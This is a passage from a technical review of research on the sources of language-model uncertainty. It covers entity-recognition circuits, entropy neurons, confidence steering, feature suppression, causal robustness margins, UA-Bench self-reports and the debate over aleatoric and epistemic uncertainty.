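| Michael Jordan's sport | Inhibit "known answer" | The model sometimes replies with words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Boost "unknown name" | The model does not decline |
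| A paper by Josh Batson | Boost "known answer" | The model invents an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Strongly inhibit "known answer" | The model declines |

The last two rows come from an error the model made without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined. When asked for one by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because Karpathy's name was familiar. They inhibited the features that would have made the model decline, and it then guessed a plausible title.

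The circuit thus seems to respond to whether a name is familiar rather than whether the model has the requested fact. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows. If "sotorasib" is a familiar name, the same misfire could lead a model to give the wrong protein variant without expressing uncertainty. The circuit also would not prompt the model to ask which performance of "Gimme Shelter" the user means, since both singers and the song may be familiar.

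It explains when the model declines to answer, but not the model's entropy. If a model almost always starts its reply with an apology when it lacks the answer, the first token is nearly certain. Entropy could therefore be low on the Batkin question while the "can't answer" features are highly active.

Lindsey and colleagues report getting satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, which they take as a sign that they found only part of the circuit. Some of their checks cannot fail because their technique holds features at chosen values up to a certain layer, which makes direct effects before that layer match the graph by construction. They give most weight to changes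 in the model's final output.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found related features in the open model Gemma 2. They asked it for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they looked for sparse autoencoder features that were active at the end of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. One of the features for known names responds to "12 Angry Men", while one for unknown names responds to "20 Angry Men", a film that does not exist.

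The researchers steered the 2-billion-parameter model on 100 questions about unknown names. Boosting the unknown-name feature made it decline to answer almost every time, and removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Boosting the known-name feature could make the model invent facts about a non-existent player. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

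They also found part of the mechanism. Certain attention heads retrieve facts about a name, and these heads normally attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Boosting the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even when the name was known. This makes the refusals harder to interpret. The model may refuse because the feature signals a missing fact, or because the intervention stopped it from retrieving a fact it has stored.

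Another concern is that Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the hidden state. If the two are at right angles, the result has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the added vector and only 0.45 with the original state. The experiment shows what happens when the added vector dominates, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature does at its normal strength.

In a separate test on another Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the feature responds to, for example, a statement that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. It may therefore represent the topic of undisclosed information as well as any uncertainty the model has.

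### Neurons that regulate entropy

A component can control how uncertain a model is without having anything to do with why it is uncertain. The clearest examples are "entropy neurons", which researchers first identified in the small model GPT-2. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) explains how these neurons can change a model's confidence with little effect on which token it ranks as most likely.

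Before computing logits, the model rescales the final hidden state to a standard size. Entropy neurons write to this state in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits, so they don't favour any particular token. But they make the state longer, so rescaling shrinks its other components and therefore the differences between logits.

Suppose two tokens have logits of 2 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the entropy is 0.37 nats. If an entropy neuron doubles the length of the vector, the logits become 1 and 0. The first token is still more likely, but the probabilities are now 0.73 and 0.27, and the entropy rises to 0.58 nats.

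Turning this neuron down would lower the entropy whether the question was ambiguous or the model lacked a fact, so the intervention's success alone would not show which was the case. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* found such neurons in LLaMA 2 7B as well as GPT-2. To find the source of the uncertainty, researchers would have to trace what activates these neurons. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) follows up on preliminary evidence that they are affected by attention heads that copy text from the prompt.

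### Steering the level of confidence

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether a model's confidence affects its decision to answer. Their experiment had four phases:

1. Models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers recorded the calibrated probability of the chosen option and, in a separate pass, the model's verbal confidence.
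2. The models answered the same questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain.
3. The researchers steered one model, Gemma 3 27B, towards higher or lower confidence on 500 of the questions.
4. They told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%.

In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Confidence from the first phase predicted abstention much better than question difficulty, wording or the availability of relevant documents did. This was a correlation, so the third phase is the main causal test.

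To build the steering vector, Kumaran and colleagues calculated a margin for each question:

m = (highest probability of an answer option) − (probability of abstaining)

They used only questions that Gemma had answered correctly, so that the vector would not just separate right answers from wrong ones. From these they chose 25 with high margins and 25 with low margins, averaged the hidden states in each group, and subtracted the low-margin average from the high-margin average. They then added or subtracted this vector at one layer, scaled to between 1.5% and 6% of the hidden state's length, which was much weaker than the steering by Ferrando and colleagues.

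| Gemma 3 27B, strongest steering | Abstained | Accuracy on answered questions | Correct answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% | 19.8% |
| Towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% | 49.9% |

Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. The last column, which is calculated from the other two, shows that when the researchers raised the model's confidence, it answered many more questions correctly but also many more incorrectly. The intervention made the model give answers it would otherwise have withheld, without supplying any facts, and only about half of those answers were right.

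### Does the vector isolate confidence?

The two groups of questions differed in both the model's confidence in its answer and its probability of abstaining. In the high-margin group, the mean probability was 0.64 for the chosen answer and 0.12 for abstaining. In the low-margin group, these were 0.29 and 0.27. The average margins differed by 0.50, of which 0.35 came from the answer and 0.15 from abstention. The vector may partly represent an inclination to choose the fifth option, and subtracting it would make the model abstain less.

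Kumaran and colleagues chose this design because they wanted to build the vector in the setting where they applied it. A cleaner comparison would match the two groups on the probability of abstaining, or build the vector from the first phase, when the models could not abstain. If that vector still changed how often Gemma abstained, the case that confidence drives the decision would be much stronger.

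The researchers also used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. They attribute 67.1% of steering's effect to a shift in probability from abstaining to the answer options, and 26.2% to a change in the rule that determines whether the model abstains at a given level of confidence.

The estimated effect that bypasses both routes is another 39% of the total, so the three percentages add up to about 132% and are not shares of a whole. The sum exceeds 100% because the statistical model is nonlinear, as Kumaran and colleagues point out.

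A more basic problem is that the first intermediate variable is almost the same as the outcome. Gemma always chose the most likely option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every answer. The variable measures the change in the difference between these same probabilities, so it would predict abstention well even if steering had only made the token for the fifth option less likely. The mediation result is therefore weak evidence that the vector acts on an earlier representation of confidence.

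The fourth phase supports the broader claim that models use confidence and a threshold as separate inputs. GPT-4o abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, and its confidence from the first phase still predicted its choices. But it did not follow the instructions exactly. They required an answer at 80% confidence when the threshold was 46%, yet it abstained half the time. Gemma largely ignored the original instructions, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. They also excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the whole analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase.

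Gemma's hidden state just before the answer contained information about both calibrated and verbal confidence, but it predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.59. The decision to abstain seems to depend on the model's confidence, not on internal information about which answers are correct.

None of this shows why the model's confidence was low. Every question had a correct option, but low confidence on the 25 low-margin questions may have come from forgotten facts, tempting wrong options or confusing wording, and the steering vector averages over all of these. The experiment is good evidence that the level of confidence affects behaviour, whatever caused it.

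### Removing doubt without adding knowledge

Suppressing certain features can make a model much more confident but hardly any more accurate. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They sorted answers by correctness and by the entropy over the four options. They counted the lowest quarter of entropies as confident and the highest quarter as uncertain, and left out the middle half.

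This 2×2 design allows comparisons that change one property at a time. Using confident right answers as the baseline, the researchers looked for sparse autoencoder features that were more active on uncertain right answers, and for features that were more active on confident wrong answers. They called features that passed both tests "confounded".

| Features in Llama 3.1 8B | Number found | Effect of suppression |
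|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | The worst single feature lowered accuracy by 10.2 points |
| Incorrectness only | 255 | Almost none on average |
| Confounded | 102 | A selected set of 55 lowered entropy by 75% |

Suppressing the 55 confounded features reduced mean entropy from 0.824 to 0.205 nats and raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0%. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen features left both almost unchanged, so the effect is specific to the selected features. Suppressing the selected features also lowered entropy and slightly raised accuracy on two other question sets, ARC-Challenge and RACE.

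By a rough estimate, the intervention made the model considerably more overconfident. If one option has most of the probability and the other three share the rest equally, the drop in entropy from 0.824 to 0.205 corresponds to a rise in the leading option's probability from about 75% to about 96%. Accuracy rose only from 62% to 63%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy would grow from about 13 points to 33.

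To choose the features, Patel and colleagues suppressed each candidate on its own and kept it only if entropy fell and accuracy did not. Suppressing the chosen features reduced entropy by 0.62 nats and slightly improved accuracy. When they selected on entropy alone, they kept 86 features, and suppressing these reduced entropy by 0.60 nats but lowered accuracy by 10.8 points. A drop in entropy therefore cannot show that an experimenter has dealt with the source of the uncertainty.

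### How firm are the feature groups?

Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features at a significance level of 0.05 and did not correct for the number of tests. Among 2,000 features unrelated to wrong answers, about 100 would pass such a test by chance, half of them in the direction the researchers were looking for. Some of the 255 incorrectness features could therefore be false positives, which would also explain why suppressing them did almost nothing. The strongest uncertainty features are much less likely to be due to chance, because their average activity differed between the groups by more than six standard deviations.

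The groups also depend on where the researchers draw the line between confident and uncertain. When they divided the answers at the median instead, 90.2% of Llama's confounded features stayed in their group, but only 7.5% of its incorrectness features did. Most of the other incorrectness features joined the confounded group, which became 4.6 times as large. This suggests that many of them had a real but weak connection to both uncertainty and incorrectness. A feature that fails one of the two tests is therefore not necessarily "pure", because a larger or more varied sample might detect the second connection.

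The suppression results are more reliable because the researchers measured them on about 7,000 questions that they had not used to select features. Llama's accuracy gain of 1.1 percentage points is about 77 more right answers. For Gemma 2 9B, suppression cut entropy from 0.529 to 0.278 nats, but accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, or about 14 answers. If the intervention changed whether 200 answers were right, chance alone would produce a net difference of about 14.

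Three of the confounded features predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.787, slightly below the 0.805 of ordinary output entropy. A system that answered only when these features indicated a good chance of being right answered 53% of the questions, with 81% accuracy. The features are therefore useful for deciding whether to answer. But the design separates confidence from correctness without distinguishing between causes of doubt, so a confounded feature may respond equally to a difficult subject, a missing fact or a badly worded question.

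### The smallest push that changes the answer

The experiments so far fixed the strength of the intervention and measured the result. In *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) instead measure the smallest strength that changes the answer, which they call the causal robustness margin.

They first use the Jacobian lens to find the word that ranks first in the most layers among the last ten, just before the model answers. Let v be the direction for that word at a given layer. They steer all ten layers with

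h′ = h + α‖h‖v/‖v‖

They increase the strength from α = ±0.01 to ±0.50 in steps of 0.01. The margin α* is the smallest size of α at which the meaning of the answer changes. For example, if the answer changes at +0.04 and at −0.07, the margin is 0.04.

Across three models and five datasets, wrong answers had smaller margins on average than right ones. The AUROC for detecting wrong answers ranged from 0.56 for Gemma 3 12B on medical examination questions to 0.75 for Qwen2.5 7B on trivia. Adding the margin to a score based on agreement between samples raised the AUROC for Gemma on trivia from 0.653 to 0.752. But on the medical questions, adding the margin to token entropy made the predictions slightly worse for all three models.

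The margin can also be large when the model has thoroughly learned a mistake. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers had a mean margin of 0.137. That was higher than the 0.127 for its right answers on PopQA, a set of factual questions about people and things.

In the most informative experiment, Komanduri and colleagues gave the models new knowledge by fine-tuning them on Wikipedia text about some of the subjects in PopQA. They used questions about other subjects as a control. If the margin reflects missing knowledge, it should grow only for the subjects in the training text.

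| Before → after training | Accuracy, trained subjects | Margin, trained subjects | Accuracy, control subjects | Margin, control subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.1% → 55.4% | 0.042 → 0.060 | 11.4% → 10.3% | 0.043 → 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.0% → 32.8% | 0.031 → 0.049 | 5.1% → 6.1% | 0.030 → 0.046 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6.1% → 43.0% | 0.012 → 0.019 | 6.2% → 7.2% | 0.015 → 0.013 |

Llama's results fit the prediction well. In Qwen, the margin grew by 0.018 for the trained subjects and by 0.016 for the controls, although accuracy on the controls hardly changed. Training seems to have made Qwen's answers harder to change whether or not it had learned the relevant facts. Gemma's increase of 0.007 is smaller than one step of the search.

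Komanduri and colleagues also looked at questions whose answers went from wrong to right. For Llama, the mean margin on these questions rose from 0.040 to 0.072, while it fell slightly on questions that stayed wrong. This is consistent with the idea that learning a fact stabilises the answer. But right answers generally have larger margins, so selecting questions that became right also selects questions likely to have high margins.

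The margin measures how fragile an answer is along one direction, and a smaller push in another direction might change the answer. The margin also doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. A model should need only a small push to switch answers whether it is almost evenly split between Merry Clayton and Lisa Fischer or between G12C and G12D. Komanduri and colleagues showed that supplying facts can increase the margin, but did not test the effect of clarifying an ambiguous question.

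### What a successful intervention proves

If a small, targeted change to one component stops a model from hesitating, and random changes of the same size do not, that component causally influences the hesitation. A probe alone cannot establish this. Researchers disagree about whether such a result also shows where the uncertainty came from.

The singer example shows why it may not. The user leaves out which performance they mean, so the model represents two possible answers, gives neither a high probability, and hesitates. Intervening at any of the later steps could make it answer "Merry Clayton" at once, but the question would be just as unclear. Conversely, steering with a *U-Space* direction can create doubt about a passage that gave no reason for it, but doubt may not normally arise that way.

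A researcher who traces the component's inputs can read the source from its label only if the label describes what the component does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found a feature in a small Qwen model that was most active when the model wrote disclaimers, such as that it has no personal thoughts or emotions. If "AI self-disclaimer" were a good description of the feature's effect, boosting it should have produced more disclaimers. Instead, the disclaimer rate fell from 87.5% without steering to 34.4% at a moderate boost and zero at a strong one. The model wrote instead about being "deep in contemplation and introspection".

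Much of that text was repetitive, so this case alone could reflect damage to the model. A feature in Gemma 2 2B gives cleaner evidence. Moderately suppressing it reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share of answers written as "we" from 5.6% to 100%, while the text remained coherent. The researchers screened 50 features in the Qwen model and found no other coherent switch of this kind. They do not conclude that such switches are rare, because steering strong enough to change that model's style had already degraded its text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also cite earlier work in which even confident descriptions of neurons often failed to predict the effects of changing them. A feature labelled "ambiguity" because it is active on ambiguous questions would therefore need its own test of what changing it does.

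Suppressing features one at a time can also hide their roles. In the Qwen model, suppressing any one of three features did little harm to recipes and repair instructions. Suppressing all three together sometimes produced recipes filled with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers made random changes of similar size. Apparently, when only one feature was suppressed, other features compensated. The incorrectness features that had no effect in the experiments of Patel and colleagues might also matter as a group.

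*Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Harshavardhan, 2026) combines a weak intervention with a loose label. Steering Gemma 2 2B along the difference between pairs of features that tend not to be active together changed 20% of the answers, compared with 14% for a random direction. The difference suggests some causal influence, but the model was already unsure about these questions, so almost any disturbance could change the answer. The study calls the questions "ambiguous" because the model's sampled answers had high entropy. But the questions came from PopQA, and a model that has never learned an obscure fact will also give varied answers.

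Researchers would have to change both a component and a source of uncertainty to show that they are connected. If a component signals missing knowledge, supplying the missing fact should make it less active, and reactivating it at its normal strength should make the model uncertain again. Clarifying an ambiguous question should not affect it. Part of this test has already been done on the known-entity circuit. Replacing an unfamiliar name with a famous one suppresses the "can't answer" features, and changing the circuit changes the response. The next step would be to teach the model which sport Michael Batkin plays and see whether those features turn off, then to teach it only Batkin's birthplace and ask about the sport again. If they turn off in both cases, the circuit is tracking the name and not the missing fact.

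## Asking the model why it is uncertain

Anyone can ask a model why it is unsure, even a closed commercial model, whereas probing, steering and suppression all need access to the model's internals. Asking adds only a few lines to the prompt, and the reply can be more specific than a direction labelled "incompleteness". A good reply about the cancer drug would be "The question is clear, but I don't know which KRAS variant sotorasib targets."

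A model asked why it is uncertain may give a plausible explanation that is not the true one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites psychology experiments in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were shown not to be the causes. A model's explanation therefore has to identify the actual source of its uncertainty, and it is more trustworthy if it depends on the model's internal state.

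### UA-Bench

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, test whether models name the right source. Their benchmark, UA-Bench, dates from April 2026 and has over 3,500 questions from six datasets. The model reasons step by step and must end with one of three outputs:

- **An answer**, if it is very confident.
- **"Data uncertain"**, if even unlimited knowledge and reasoning could not produce a single correct answer because the question is ambiguous or incomplete.
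- **"Model uncertain"**, if a single correct answer exists but the model is not confident of finding it without tools such as web search.

The singer question belongs under "data uncertain" and the drug question under "model uncertain". The coin toss question fits neither definition because it is unambiguous and complete, and nobody can know the result in advance.

The answerable knowledge questions usually require a web search, which the models were not allowed to do. The unanswerable ones include what people born deaf hear when they think. For reasoning, the answerable questions are olympiad mathematics problems, and the unanswerable ones are easier problems with a necessary condition missing. "Model uncertain" is the right output for any answerable question that the model fails to answer correctly, so no question is labelled this way in advance, and each model has its own set.

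Each of the 18 models gets two F1 scores, which combine how often a model uses a label when it should with how reliable the label is when used. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Knowledge: accuracy | Knowledge: data F1 | Knowledge: model F1 | Reasoning: accuracy | Reasoning: data F1 | Reasoning: model F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 78.2 | 66.6 | 38.1 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
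| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 62.5 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.3 | 72.0 | 29.0 | 89.8 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 73.2 | 53.2 | 78.9 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 14.4 | 67.9 | 40.5 | 80.0 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate of the 18 models on both kinds of task, but it was poor at reporting its own limits on knowledge questions. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B, which reasons at length before answering, never used "model uncertain" for a mathematics problem it failed. In all five pairs of Qwen3 models, the thinking version had the lower model score on reasoning tasks, although in three pairs it had the higher score on knowledge tasks. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for strong reasoning makes models treat every problem as solvable.

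They also read through the errors and found that models confused flaws in the question with their own limitations, and vice versa. One problem compares the speeds at which two people make chocolates but never gives either speed. Models often introduced symbols for the missing amounts and then reported being unable to work them out. Another question asks which joke an editor removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. That question has a definite answer, but models that didn't know it frequently called the question vague.

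### What the F1 scores measure

Let a be the share of unanswerable questions that the model labels "data uncertain", and b the share of its failed answerable questions that get the same label. Precision is a / (a + b) and recall is a, so the formula in the paper simplifies to

data F1 = 2a / (1 + a + b)

For "model uncertain", let c be the share of failed answerable questions that get this label, and d the share of unanswerable questions that wrongly get it:

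model F1 = 2c / (1 + c + d)

A confident wrong answer lowers c as much as a wrong label does. Suppose two models each fail 100 answerable questions, label 17 of them "model uncertain" and never use that label for an unanswerable question. The first gives wrong answers to the remaining 83, and the second labels them "data uncertain". Both score 0.34 / 1.17, or 29%, although the first model fails to abstain and the second abstains but names the wrong source of uncertainty.

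Gemini 3 Flash has this score on knowledge questions, and its data score does not settle which problem it has. Given both scores, it could have answered wrongly on anywhere from 5% to 83% of the questions it failed. It would be more informative to report how often a model abstains when it would otherwise be wrong, and then how often it names the right source when it abstains.

The data scores also look better than they are. A program that labelled every question "data uncertain" would have a = b = 1 and score 66.7%, not far below Gemini's 72.0%. A program that chose between the labels at random would average 50% over the two scores, and eight of the 18 models did worse than that on knowledge tasks.

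The answerable and unanswerable questions also come from different datasets, so a model could do well by labelling olympiad problems "model uncertain" and easier ones "data uncertain", without assessing its own abilities. Matched versions of the same question, like those in *Why Don't You Know?*, would rule this out.

### More specific reports and newer models

UA-Bench tests only whether models can identify the type of uncertainty. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (August 2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models can name the missing facts. They removed up to four facts from logic problems and gave the problems to models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models said that nothing was missing in only 0.6% of cases. But when two facts were missing, no model identified exactly the right set more than 40% of the time, and with three missing, none exceeded 20%. Telling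 the models how many facts were missing helped only a little. The models solved the problems once they had the facts, so the difficulty was working out what to ask for.

This weakens the claim that self-reports can identify a specific gap, at least when several facts are missing. But a model can work out which facts are missing from these problems by analysing the question, so the test provides little evidence of whether it can report what it has failed to learn.

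*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested self-reports in models that carry out tasks step by step. At each step, the model rated its confidence in its next action and how incomplete the user's request was. If the second rating reached 0.5, the model had to ask for clarification. Half of the requests lacked important details. On household tasks in June 2026, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on only 48% of the incomplete requests, though 94% of the requests it asked about were incomplete. On shopping tasks, it asked about 11% of the incomplete requests.

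Asking for the two numbers separately worked better than asking for a single confidence score. Across five models, the average F1 for clarification was 0.68 on household tasks and 0.46 on shopping tasks. But since half of the requests were incomplete, a model that always asked for clarification would score 0.67. Average task success fell slightly, from 28.6% with a simple confidence prompt to 27.0%. Matsnev also found cases where the model spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was complete.

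Models can also recognise a problem without acting on it. In an example from *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 called a salary problem "a bit ambiguous" in its reasoning but answered anyway. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than their non-reasoning counterparts, and often gave definite answers even when their reasoning expressed uncertainty. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (May 2026) reported that frontier models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. In some of the UA-Bench misses, the model may therefore have identified the right source in its reasoning but not in its final output.

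Newer models are better at avoiding wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has an accuracy of 79% and an index of 67, so it gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions and declined about 9%. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis gave the model's predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, an accuracy of 67% and an index of 43, which implies 24% wrong and again about 9% declined. The newer model declined about 43% of the questions it did not get right, up from 27%. But models aren't asked why they abstain, so the test doesn't show whether newer models are also better at naming the source of their uncertainty.

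### Training models to name the source

Ren and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to teach two small models to name the source of their uncertainty. They started with mathematics problems that have known answers. GPT-5 mini removed necessary information from some problems and made others extremely difficult. The incomplete problems were labeled "data uncertain" and the extremely difficult ones "model uncertain". The 5,000 training problems consisted of 2,852 originals, 554 incomplete problems and 1,594 extremely difficult ones.

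A correct answer or label earned 1 point. Responding "model uncertain" to an original problem earned 0, and anything else cost 1 point.

| F1 scores (%) | Knowledge: data | Knowledge: model | Reasoning: data | Reasoning: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 67.6 | 7.6 | 68.6 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on answerable problems only | 69.6 | 1.7 | 21.4 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with uncertainty labels | 69.0 | 20.7 | 68.5 | 53.5 |
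| Qwen3-8B thinking, before training | 60.8 | 35.6 | 47.4 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-8B thinking, trained with uncertainty labels | 71.2 | 54.1 | 66.2 | 60.8 |

The gains were large, and accuracy did not fall. Ordinary training on answerable problems made Qwen3-4B much worse at recognising incomplete ones, so the improvement came from the added labels, not from extra mathematics training.

It is less clear whether the models learned to judge their own abilities. The rewards for the original problems encourage this. A model with a probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 points on average if it answers and 0 if it says "model uncertain", so it should answer only when p is above one half. But for the other 43% of the training problems, the correct label depends only on how GPT-5 mini rewrote the problem. A second model checked that each very difficult problem had a unique answer, but the researchers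 did not check whether the model in training could solve it.

The instructions for making problems harder suggested ranges of a million or more and answers with high numerical precision. A model could learn to say "model uncertain" when it sees such features, regardless of its own abilities. The better scores on knowledge questions, which look nothing like the training problems, are evidence that it learned something more general. But it may have learned only to say "model uncertain" more readily when a question looks difficult. A stronger test would use questions that one model can answer and another cannot, and check whether the second model says "model uncertain" more often.

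### Are the reports grounded in internal states?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes accurate self-reports from grounded ones, which depend causally on the state they describe. A model can correctly call itself a transformer because it learned this in training, without inspecting its own architecture. To test for grounding, researchers plant a concept in the model's hidden states and check whether the model reports it. Models can report it, but inconsistently. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (September 2026) identified internal components that influence whether a model reports such a change and where in the text the model places it. Researchers planted the state in both studies, so the results may not apply to uncertainty that arises from a question.

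There is stronger evidence that a model's stated confidence draws on an internal assessment of its answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemma 3 27B estimates its confidence at the line break after its answer, before it reaches the request for a rating. Copying the hidden state at that position from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer were unchanged. Hidden states at that position explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for six measures based on token probabilities. The experiment did not examine why the model was more or less confident.

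Ratings of other states can be less reliable. *Don't Ask* (2026) studied numerical self-reports of emotion-like states and found that asking for a rating disturbed the state being measured. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (August 2026) asked eight models to report on changes to their own computation and to rate their confidence in each report. Only two models' ratings predicted better than chance which reports were correct, with AUROCs of 0.647 and 0.587.

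A model could reveal more about its uncertainty by describing the answers it considers possible. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) compared such descriptions with 50 sampled answers to the same question, using a score that is lower when the description carries more of the same information. Qwen2.5 72B scored 96 when it reasoned about the possible answers and described them, worse than the 91 it scored by giving only its most likely answer. On 36% of questions, its description offered several options although its samples contained only one. The score improved to 84 when the model sampled 20 answers and then summarised them. The better description came from reading outputs rather than from introspection, as with a second model that diagnoses the first.

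Some researchers set a stricter standard, requiring a model to know more about itself than another model can learn from the same evidence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applied this standard to temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the program picks tokens. When judging whether their own sentences were generated at a high or low temperature, models did no better than chance and no better than other models. They therefore could not recognise decoding randomness, one possible source of varied answers.

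Evidence on other kinds of self-report is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped predict that behaviour better than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Both improved, but neither predicted its own answers better than the other model did after training on the same data.

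Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for such private knowledge in hidden states instead of self-reports. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model. The two models were both right or both wrong on 75% to 80% of questions, so a probe using the other model's hidden states could do well just by predicting whether that other model would be right. On questions where only one of the two was right, probes using the model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions but none for mathematics.

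Ren and colleagues trained their models only on mathematics, so the models may have learned to rely mostly on signs of difficulty that any model could detect. Training each model on factual questions, labeled by whether that model gets them wrong, would give it more opportunity to use information found only in its own hidden states.

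## The case that uncertainty has no single well-defined source

The labels "data uncertain" and "model uncertain" are useful only if they describe different things. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the older distinction behind them, between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, breaks down for chatbots. Researchers define the two kinds in contradictory ways, and what counts as "irreducible" depends on which model they choose. In practice, estimates barely separate the two kinds, and a conversation can turn one into the other. They conclude that one or two numbers are not enough to describe a chatbot's uncertainty, and that the chatbot should identify what the user left out, ask about it and explain any remaining uncertainty.

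If they are right, there may be no single source of uncertainty to find inside a network. But their evidence counts mostly against the two labels, and much less against the idea that uncertainty has identifiable causes.

### Maximal or minimal?

The main example is a learner that predicts a yes-or-no outcome and has ruled out all but two models. One model gives "yes" a probability of 0 and the other gives it a probability of 1. The learner assigns equal probability to the two models.

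If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between plausible models, it is at its maximum in this example, with mutual information at 0.69 nats. If it means the number of models that still fit the data, it is close to its minimum, because only two remain out of infinitely many. Other researchers measure how far a question lies from the training data, which the example does not give enough information to determine.

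For example, a language model might narrow sotorasib's target to G12C or G12D. The two answers are incompatible, but the model would have ruled out every other protein.

The conflict is clearer beside a learner that knows nothing and considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely:

| What the learner believes about the probability of "yes" | Total entropy (nats) | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Variance of the probability |
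|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is either 0 or 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| It could be anything from 0 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.083 |

Wimmer and colleagues argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that an ignorant learner should have the most epistemic uncertainty, but that mutual information is not highest for such a learner. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses better than it measures ignorance.

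Kirchhof and colleagues go further and state that the axioms in that paper, which are conditions that any good measure should meet, require the two-model learner's epistemic uncertainty to be close to zero, but the axioms do not imply this. One axiom requires the ignorant learner to have the maximum epistemic uncertainty. Another requires that epistemic uncertainty never falls when a belief spreads out around the same average. Moving each probability θ to 1 with chance θ, and to 0 otherwise, turns the ignorant belief into the two-model belief. This spreads the belief out without changing its average, so the two-model learner must also have the maximum. In the strict version of the second axiom, where spreading must increase the uncertainty, the two axioms contradict each other.

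Disagreement and counting still conflict, but the case for "minimal" is weaker than it looks. The variance-based measures in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) also rank the two-model learner higher (last column of the table).

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) see less of a contradiction here. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, they derive the measures of uncertainty from the rule used to score predictions. Scoring by the logarithm of the probability leads to entropy and mutual information, while scoring by squared error leads to variance. This explains why several measures exist, although someone still has to choose the rule.

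The definitions also disagree only about how much epistemic uncertainty the learner has. They agree that a single observed outcome would remove it, because that outcome would show which of the two models is right.

### Irreducible by what means?

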